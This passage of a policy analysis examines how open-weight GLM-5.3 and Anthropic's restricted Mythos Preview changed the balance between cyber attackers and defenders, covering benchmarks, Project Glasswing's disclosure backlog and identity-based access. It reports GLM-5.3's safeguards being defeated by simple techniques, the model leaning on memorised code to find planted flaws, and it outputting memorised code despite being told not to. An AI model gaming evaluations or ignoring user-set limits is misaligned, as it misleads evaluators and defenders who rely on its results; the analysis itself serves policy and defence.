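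The exploitation scores should be read with care. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each step towards an exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% doesn't mean that it broke into more than half of the targets. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed. As noze points out, it ran only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one other model this way, and the American models' results come from elsewhere.

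### What outside testers found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April. Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself and counted only complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%).

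The difference is too small to rank the two. Both rates are much lower than the 21 of 41 flaws that Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview in May. That figure counts flaws for which the model wrote at least one complete exploit, whereas the new rates count every attempt, and there would be ten attempts per flaw.

In another Anthropic test, each model had to make a program jump to instructions the attacker chose, as in the attack on the hospital's document server. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview on 6, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on none.

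Anthropic's researchers then tried GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated environments. The model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine in about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

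The smaller Flash model received public information about two known flaws and linked them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Attackers do this kind of work to break into organizations, such as hospitals, that haven't installed an available patch.

Anthropic also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to remove or get around. The published model refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against safeguarded Claude models. Within days of the launch, several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3.

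Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these results. Tom's Hardware suggests, while calling the idea speculation, that companies with closed models oppose open ones partly because customers are leaving for cheaper alternatives.

However, other testers' results support Anthropic's findings about capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind leading US systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself claims a similar increase.

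The security company Irregular tested whether the published model, GLM-5.3, could carry out whole attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, recover from failed approaches and move between machines until it reached the target data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that it completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

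Even without modification, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Whatever Z.ai did during the two-week delay did not make the public version refuse offensive work in these tests.

A further test by Irregular casts some doubt on GLM-5.3's scores for finding vulnerabilities. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. Recalling the original code can reveal what was changed. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made.

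CyberGym scores may be inflated in a similar way, because the test uses known vulnerabilities. Z.ai removed the code's version history and blocked most internet access, but neither step erases what a model learned in training. GLM-5.3 might do worse on a hospital's private software, which it has never seen. Irregular has observed closed models using memorised code too, so memorisation is not a reason to rank GLM-5.3 below them.

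In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Defenders should therefore check that it keeps to the limits they set before giving it access to live systems.

### What the release added to attackers' abilities

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from closed models and other existing tools. An exploit written by GLM-5.3 doesn't by itself show that publishing the model made anyone less safe, because the attacker might have obtained the exploit some other way.

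The test from Kapoor and colleagues begins with a specific threat. The analyst works out how much of that risk exists without open models and which defences already deal with it, then looks for evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. The analyst then assesses how easily defenders can adapt and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

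The same steps apply to GLM-5.3. A criminal of moderate skill might want to turn newly published patches into exploits before hospitals install them. Before August 2026, he could hire an expert, use older tools, try to trick a hosted model or download an earlier open one. Hospitals' defenses against him were patching, network monitoring and the safeguards on hosted models.

Earlier open models were already useful to him. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February. CAISI later scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2. But when US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not reach the top score, which requires running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. DeepLearning.AI cites this as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat".

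That reassurance doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which wrote complete exploits in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. Its release most clearly added the ability to finish an exploit against a hardened target, which earlier open models lacked. It added much less ability to find flaws, since Kimi K3 scored only a few points lower on CyberGym.

KIberblick doubts that the release lowered the barrier for attackers much, since anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. The argument holds for simpler attacks, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused very few hacking exercises in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. But the hosted models that were best at exploitation also had the strictest safeguards, and Fable refused all 117 attempts. A criminal who needs a complete exploit might therefore pay the $20 and get only refusals and a banned account.

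A fairer comparison is with Z.ai's own hosted service, which had offered GLM-5.3 since 14 August. Some of the problems Anthropic found come from weak safeguards and would exist even if Z.ai had never published the weights. By publishing them, Z.ai lost the ability to strengthen those safeguards later, or to notice an attacker and close their account.

Cost might keep some attackers away, such as teenagers, but a ransomware gang could afford to run the model. Tom's Hardware estimates that renting eight suitable processors costs about $30 an hour, and that generating 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It concludes that the dangerous capabilities are less attainable than Anthropic implies. But the estimate assumes that the machines produce only about 100 tokens a second in total. A host normally serves many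 requests at once, which lowers the cost per token. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, or $440 for 100 million.

Defenders can adapt by patching faster and by scanning their code with the same model. How well this works depends on the target. Maintainers of a busy open-source project can use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw, then fix it and release a patch within days. The hospital can't rewrite its document server, so it has to wait for the maker's patch and then install it without interrupting care. An attacker with the same model can start working on an attack as soon as the patch appears.

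On this evidence, releasing GLM-5.3 openly added risk, but that risk was concentrated. It was probably highest for organisations that patch slowly and face criminals with some skill and money. States with their own exploit developers gained less from the model. It is uncertain how many criminals switched to GLM-5.3 and how many flaws defenders fixed with it.

The test can also miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Nobody can recall a published model, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If another company published a slightly better model than GLM-5.3, the added risk would look small. Ten releases, each slightly better than the last, could all pass the test and together put attackers far ahead of where they started.

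### Attacks and defensive work on record

Documented cases provide less evidence about the balance than the tests do. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and it can direct a hosted model as easily as a downloaded one. The case therefore shows that attackers use freely available AI software, but not that open weights made the attack possible. Bianco provides more direct evidence, describing state-sponsored groups that moved to other models after losing their hosted accounts.

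Defensive use is easier to document because defenders have reason to talk about it. Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 is the best example because it dealt with a real intrusion and the hosted alternatives had failed. Z.ai's ledger covers more ground, with 2,436 flaws, but the company is reporting on a product it sells. The ledger's value depends on how many of those flaws maintainers confirm and repair.

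These examples cannot show whether open models help attackers or defenders more, because a company that uses GLM-5.3 to repair a flaw may announce it, while a gang that exploits one won't name the model it used.

### The dispute over open models with cyber skills

On 17 August, three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement in a post warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. That doesn't make him wrong about open models, but it shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that a model will do no harm.

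Writing for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the capabilities available to malicious actors, but concede that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities. Anthropic wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, and developers to put safeguards around models with advanced cyber skills. It also argues that defenders need access to capable models as these abilities spread. Supporters of open models make a similar argument.

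Supporters think publishing weights is a good way to provide that access. DeepLearning.AI argues that all users benefit when companies release weights for everyone "to study, modify, and run on their own hardware". KIberblick points out that any firm with its own cluster now has a tool of this class whose terms of use don't block security analysis. It considers the optimistic reading as well supported as the pessimistic one. noze is more resigned and advises defenders to assume their adversaries already have the model.

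Both sides expect these abilities to spread. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by traeai, called GLM-5.3 a step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". Anthropic made the same prediction when it restricted Mythos Preview. They mostly disagree about whether delaying the spread is worth the harm to defenders. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI encourages defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

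Delaying the release of the weights is valuable if defenders can repair most of the important flaws in that time, and Z.ai's two-week delay was short. If defenders can't, because they have no access to the restricted models or are too slow to patch, the delay mainly keeps a useful tool from them. Attackers with stolen accounts, jailbreaks or their own experts would keep attacking in the meantime.

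Anthropic's proposal for independent testing is easier to defend than a general ban on open models, but only if the tests come before publication. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Anthropic published its assessment on 29 September and Japan's institute on 30 October. If any of them had found a far more serious danger, Z.ai could have restricted its hosted service that day, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have had a working copy.

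## Restricted release to chosen partners: Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations but withheld it from the public, hoping the organisations would repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

### How a few partners' patches could protect everyone

Hand-picked partners use the model to search their own code for flaws, fix them and release patches. Everyone else who depends on that software becomes safer without using the model.

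Suppose the invented hospitals run their document server on Linux, and the server program's maker is not a partner. If Mythos finds a flaw in Linux, the Linux maintainers can publish a patch that protects the hospitals from that flaw once they install it. But nobody has used Mythos to check the server program, so the missing length check remains unfixed.

A developer that chooses partners by hand can check 50 well-known organisations much more thoroughly than it could check thousands of applicants. But outsiders benefit only through patches, so they gain little if partners find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

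### From 50 organisations to a wider programme

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to search their code for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests on their own systems.

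Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to run the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic thus initially committed up to 25 times as much to the use of its own model as to the open-source groups that would have to deal with many of the findings.

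On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the new members, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources saying they included the security companies Netskope and Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

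Even 200 partners were a small fraction of those who needed help. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

In August Anthropic put more of its funding towards fixing flaws. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch widely used projects. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join, and moved the existing partners into the least restricted tier.

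### What the partners reported finding

Security teams usually rate a vulnerability's severity as low, medium, high or critical, depending on how much harm it could do. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

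Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. The figure is unusually informative because it counts vulnerabilities that were fixed. Part of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

By October Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, were rated critical or high.

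These totals are self-reported, and outsiders can't inspect most of the flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if partners with a lot to report were more willing to answer.

It is also unclear what a partner had to do before calling a flaw verified. For the open-source scans, Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce the findings. Partners worked with third parties to sort their own findings, and there is no mention of a common test in press accounts of the October total. The partners' published counts also cover different things. Cloudflare's 2,000 are bugs of every severity, while Mozilla's 271 are vulnerabilities it had already fixed. Adding such figures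 together gives a rough idea of how much the partners found, but little indication of how many attacks they prevented.

The severity ratings are less trustworthy than the totals because Claude tends to rate flaws too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers who received the reports. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. If Glasswing partners relied on the model's ratings, the figure of 33,000 is probably too high.

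### From a candidate to an installed patch

The open-source scans are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes counts for each stage. By 22 May it had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects and collected 23,019 candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet.

In the next stage, triage, someone at Anthropic or one of the outside firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic or the firm then reports the flaw privately to the project's maintainers, a step called disclosure. The maintainers write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

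Anthropic gave these figures in May for flaws that the model or a human reviewer considered high or critical:

| Stage | Flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by an outside firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reported flaws were unchecked, because certain maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity. Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about.

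The table has no row for patch installations because Anthropic does not count them. On the project's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

### A forged certificate in wolfSSL

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate to prove its identity. Before continuing, the device checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate.

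Mythos Preview found a flaw in how wolfSSL checked certificates and built an exploit that could forge them. An attacker could have run a fake bank website that a vulnerable device accepted as genuine, and the customer would have seen nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the flaw is critical and certificates could be forged for any host.

The maintainers patched the library, so updated copies should reject the forged certificates. But manufacturers build libraries like wolfSSL into their own products. If a hospital's patient monitor contains the library, the monitor's maker has to add the corrected version and release an update, which the hospital then has to install. The monitor can stay exposed for months after the maintainers release their patch.

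### Why repairs fell behind

In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since much of the usual 90-day repair period remained. It also suspected that it was missing patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding work for people who were already overloaded.

Running a model on more code takes little human effort, whereas a maintainer has to understand each report, decide whether the flaw matters and write a change that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average.

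Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they controlled the code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure.

By November, timing was a weaker explanation for the low number of patches. On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws and 5,087 reports to maintainers across 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches.

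Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have repaired only about 40% of that early group in more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some early reports may have been duplicates. The queue also grew between the two dates, as the number of candidates rose by almost 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500.

Flaws become more dangerous while they wait in this queue. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear the backlog at its early pace. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, which shows that other people, including attackers, can discover the same flaws independently. From late August, attackers could use GLM-5.3 to search the same projects.

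Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which scans projects on request and leaves maintainers to sort the results. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The dashboard listed 3,225 such direct reports in November, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

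Skipping the outside review gets reports to maintainers sooner, but they then have to weed out the false ones themselves. For example, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked at by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided.

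Maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. A short deadline pushes a company with paid engineers to act, but an overworked volunteer may miss it, and the details then become public while the software is still vulnerable.

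### Attempts to find the same flaws with smaller models

Several researchers have questioned whether defenders needed Mythos to find these flaws. Their main test case is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on a machine over the network without logging in. Anthropic had presented it as one of Mythos Preview's leading discoveries.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE, which sells its own system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, describes an experiment with eight small, cheap open-weight models. It isolated the relevant code and gave it to them. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

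Isolating the code made the task much easier, because AISLE's models received the right part of a huge codebase, whereas Mythos had to find the few faulty lines in it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models also got a description of what to look for and hints about the type of bug. A score of eight out of eight on flawed code also doesn't show how often a model raises false alarms, since a model that called every function vulnerable would have scored the same.

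AISLE answered with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. It used nano-analyzer, a simple program that has a model search an entire codebase without being told where the flaws are. The program detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. AISLE also reported new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers had confirmed, which is stronger evidence than rediscovering a flaw Anthropic had already announced.

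In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar had more trouble finding the flaw. The test ran AISLE's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on local hardware. Both models seemed to have missed the flaw until a re-run cast doubt on that result. Someone who didn't already know about the flaw would have had little reason to run the scan again.

Together, these experiments weaken Anthropic's suggestion that finding such flaws required an exceptional model. Many organisations outside Glasswing could have started searching their code in April with cheaper tools, though probably with more work and less reliable results.

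The experiments provide much less evidence about exploits. AISLE's models recognised flaws, but Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks, and in May it scored far above every other model on ExploitBench. The restriction therefore probably denied attackers little bug-finding ability, but it did deny them a large advantage in exploitation until similar models appeared.

### Criticisms of the project

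The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, so the project improved their products first. Three of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could gain an advantage over rivals without access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

Anthropic argues for choosing these partners because their patches reach the most people. A flaw in Windows threatens far more people than one in the invented document server, whose maker could hardly claim that an attack would affect 100 million. Large companies also have engineers to act on the findings. These are good reasons to start with Microsoft, and the June expansion and the open-source scans extended the benefits beyond the first group. But they don't help a hospital that depends on a program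 too obscure for anyone to pick. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the project achieved. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic had released too few details and was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he was puzzled that almost none of the reported flaws had patches.

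Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger that lists a hash, a short string computed from the full description, for each open-source flaw it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the procedure.

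The ledger makes it hard for Anthropic to invent a discovery afterwards, but a hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. It doesn't cover the much larger number of flaws that partners found in their own software.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger to argue that the project is failing. Garrity, who also wrote this analysis, counted 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, so by that measure repairs were slow but had not stalled. The ledger hides most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which is too harsh because most of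 those findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen.

Garrity's doubts about accuracy are better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings reviewed by outside firms were true positives, but this includes flaws that other people had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had also asked the firms to prioritise the serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 31,000 findings they hadn't reviewed.

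VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but the number could also be low because users installed the patches in time.

Another criticism is that restricting access benefits Anthropic. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and partners who try it for free may become paying customers. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* (2026) notes that the June expansion followed Anthropic's confidential filing to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

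Anthropic had a commercial interest, but the danger it described was not just marketing. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic's critics have interests as well, since AISLE sells a competing system and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. The best evidence for the project would be more results like Mozilla's, in which a partner names the product and version and reports how many flaws it has fixed.

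## The case for identity-based access as a middle option

Project Glasswing did little for the maker of the hospitals' document server because the company was too obscure for Anthropic to pick. Under identity-based access, the maker and the penetration tester whose request for an exploit Fable refuses could both apply to use the model. The AI developer would check who applicants are and what work they do, and would reject a ransomware gang if the checks worked.

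Researchers proposed identity-based access years before OpenAI began piloting it for security work in February 2026. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave the example of a developer that doesn't want people to diagnose patients with its language model. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for that purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that users might have to authenticate themselves, perhaps as certified cybersecurity experts, before getting dual-use capabilities, but called such proposals hypothetical. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlined a review in which the developer writes a policy on acceptable uses, asks applicants what they intend to do, and vets their identity and trustworthiness.

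### The premises

The argument for identity-based access has four premises:

1. The same request can come from a defender or a criminal, so a developer can't decide from the text alone.
2. Who is asking, for what work and under what controls is evidence of what they intend.
3. Developers can gather that evidence at an acceptable cost.
4. Attackers can't easily fake the evidence or get the capability elsewhere.

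If all of them hold, a developer that verifies its users can help defenders far more than blocking would, while helping attackers far less than open release would.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes most of this argument, with biology as the main example. The danger of answering some questions, such as which viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, depends on who asks and why. A developer that looks only at the text of a request will refuse some honest people and answer some dangerous ones.

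Linder and colleagues' method of judging requests by their technical content partly challenges the premise about text. A developer can learn a good deal from the content about how much damage an answer could do, but not whether this particular person will do it. Wybitul's scheme uses both content and identity. A classifier sorts the model's answer into a risk category, and the system then checks whether the user has the credential for that category.

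Identity-based access needs evidence beyond the user's own statement, because anyone can write "I'm authorised to test this server". A verified employer or professional certificate is better evidence because it takes more effort to fake.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote one and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined to run the exploit against a live website but offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for more closely vetted users, built the live attack and tested it on a local server.

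OpenAI's own examples also expose a gap in this approach. OpenAI can know that someone is a penetration tester without knowing whether the owner of that website hired her. It acknowledges that it also needs confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity is good evidence about a person's usual work but much weaker evidence about a single job. If somebody has stolen her account, her identity is misleading, because the developer then trusts the thief. Stolen accounts and dishonest employees therefore count against the premise that identity is evidence of intent.

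An identity check can be useful even when it reveals nothing about the user's intent. Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter misuse by people who know the developer has their name. The deterrent should work better on a teenager than on a hacker working for a government.

Wybitul estimates that a basic check through an existing identity service costs under $2 per user, paid once. Checking 10,000 people would therefore cost less than $20,000, a trivial amount for a large AI company. Verifying that a small security firm is genuine takes longer and costs more.

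Users can lose out too, and how much they lose depends on what they could do before. If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off, because a user who dislikes the check can accept the refusal. If it asks for verification before work that people could previously do freely, some honest users lose access. All verified users give up some privacy, since the developer can connect their names with their requests. Other users can't get verified because they can't obtain the right certificate in their country. People who complain that defenders are excluded are disputing the premise that these losses are acceptable.

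The last premise can fail in two ways. An attacker might pass the check with forged documents or a front company, or might skip it and download GLM-5.3. Just Security argues that restricting release helps only temporarily, because other companies will match the restricted model. OpenAI largely agrees. It expected open-weight models with cyber skills when it launched the pilot, and its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, predicts that such capabilities will almost certainly become available worldwide. By OpenAI's account, then, the premise holds only for a while, and the case for checking identities depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

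If a restriction stops attackers from buying access to a model, they have more reason to steal it. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that limiting a model to selected defenders makes it a high-value target. Managed access therefore works only if the developer can secure the model against theft.

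### OpenAI's three principles

OpenAI presents its programme as a middle course between "unrestricted release" and access for only a few selected organisations. In its action plan, it calls this approach "controlled acceleration". Under it, vetting, monitoring and limits on use are stricter for more powerful or permissive models.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out three principles for identity-based access, including one the company calls democratized access. OpenAI wants to decide who gets access by clear, objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks carry out on new customers, and to automate the process over time. It rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

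This describes the lowest tier well. A person who passes the identity check gets a model with fewer refusals, and OpenAI doesn't have to choose between her and another applicant. The criteria for the higher tiers leave more room for judgement. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and its action plan favours companies whose work protects thousands or millions of people. The maker of the document server could easily prove its identity and still do badly on "defensive impact". The upper tiers resemble Glasswing in that respect.

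OpenAI also sets the criteria for access and earns money from the customers it admits. Axios observes that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while selling them to everyone they approve. Aspen Digital wants public rules on who is eligible for advanced models, which would at least let rejected applicants see the developer's requirements.

Another principle is iterative deployment, which means releasing a model to a limited group, learning from how they use it, and adjusting safeguards and access. Trusted Access began as a pilot in February and grew into a larger programme, for which OpenAI announced a target in April of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack work, and planned to include all approved customers of that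 tier within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The company can also restrict access by lowering a user's tier, cutting quotas or asking people to verify themselves again.

OpenAI's remaining principle is to invest in what it calls ecosystem resilience, through grants and tools for people who repair software. OpenAI says that by April it had offered free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to over 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. It plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities, which often can't run such models themselves, through the security companies that already serve them.

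Maintainers need this support because finding more flaws gives them more work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), an analysis of the economics of finding and fixing flaws, predicts that cheap discovery will move the bottleneck to checking reports, reviewing patches and releasing them. Glasswing's backlog fits that prediction. If OpenAI gave another 1,000 people a model that finds flaws but did nothing for maintainers, the same bottleneck could delay much of the benefit.

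### Matching access to the capability and the defender

Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) returns to "differential access", a framework they published in May 2025. They wanted developers to arrange access to cyber capabilities in ways that widen the gap between defenders and attackers. The framework has three approaches, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous.

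Under Promote Access, the developer makes lower-risk capabilities widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may offer defenders early access or discounts to encourage adoption. Manage Access is for medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities, and gives different users different levels of access after identity checks. Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would let a small criminal gang attack like a well-funded state.

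A developer can grade the model in each area of security on an AISI scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should treat it as a 5.

The developer then has to consider who would use the model. Defenders differ in maturity (how secure they are and how well they can use AI tools) and in criticality (how much other people depend on them). More capable models generally need more mature users. Microsoft is both mature and critical. A hospital is also critical, but it may have nobody who can supervise the model or keep the model's login from being stolen.

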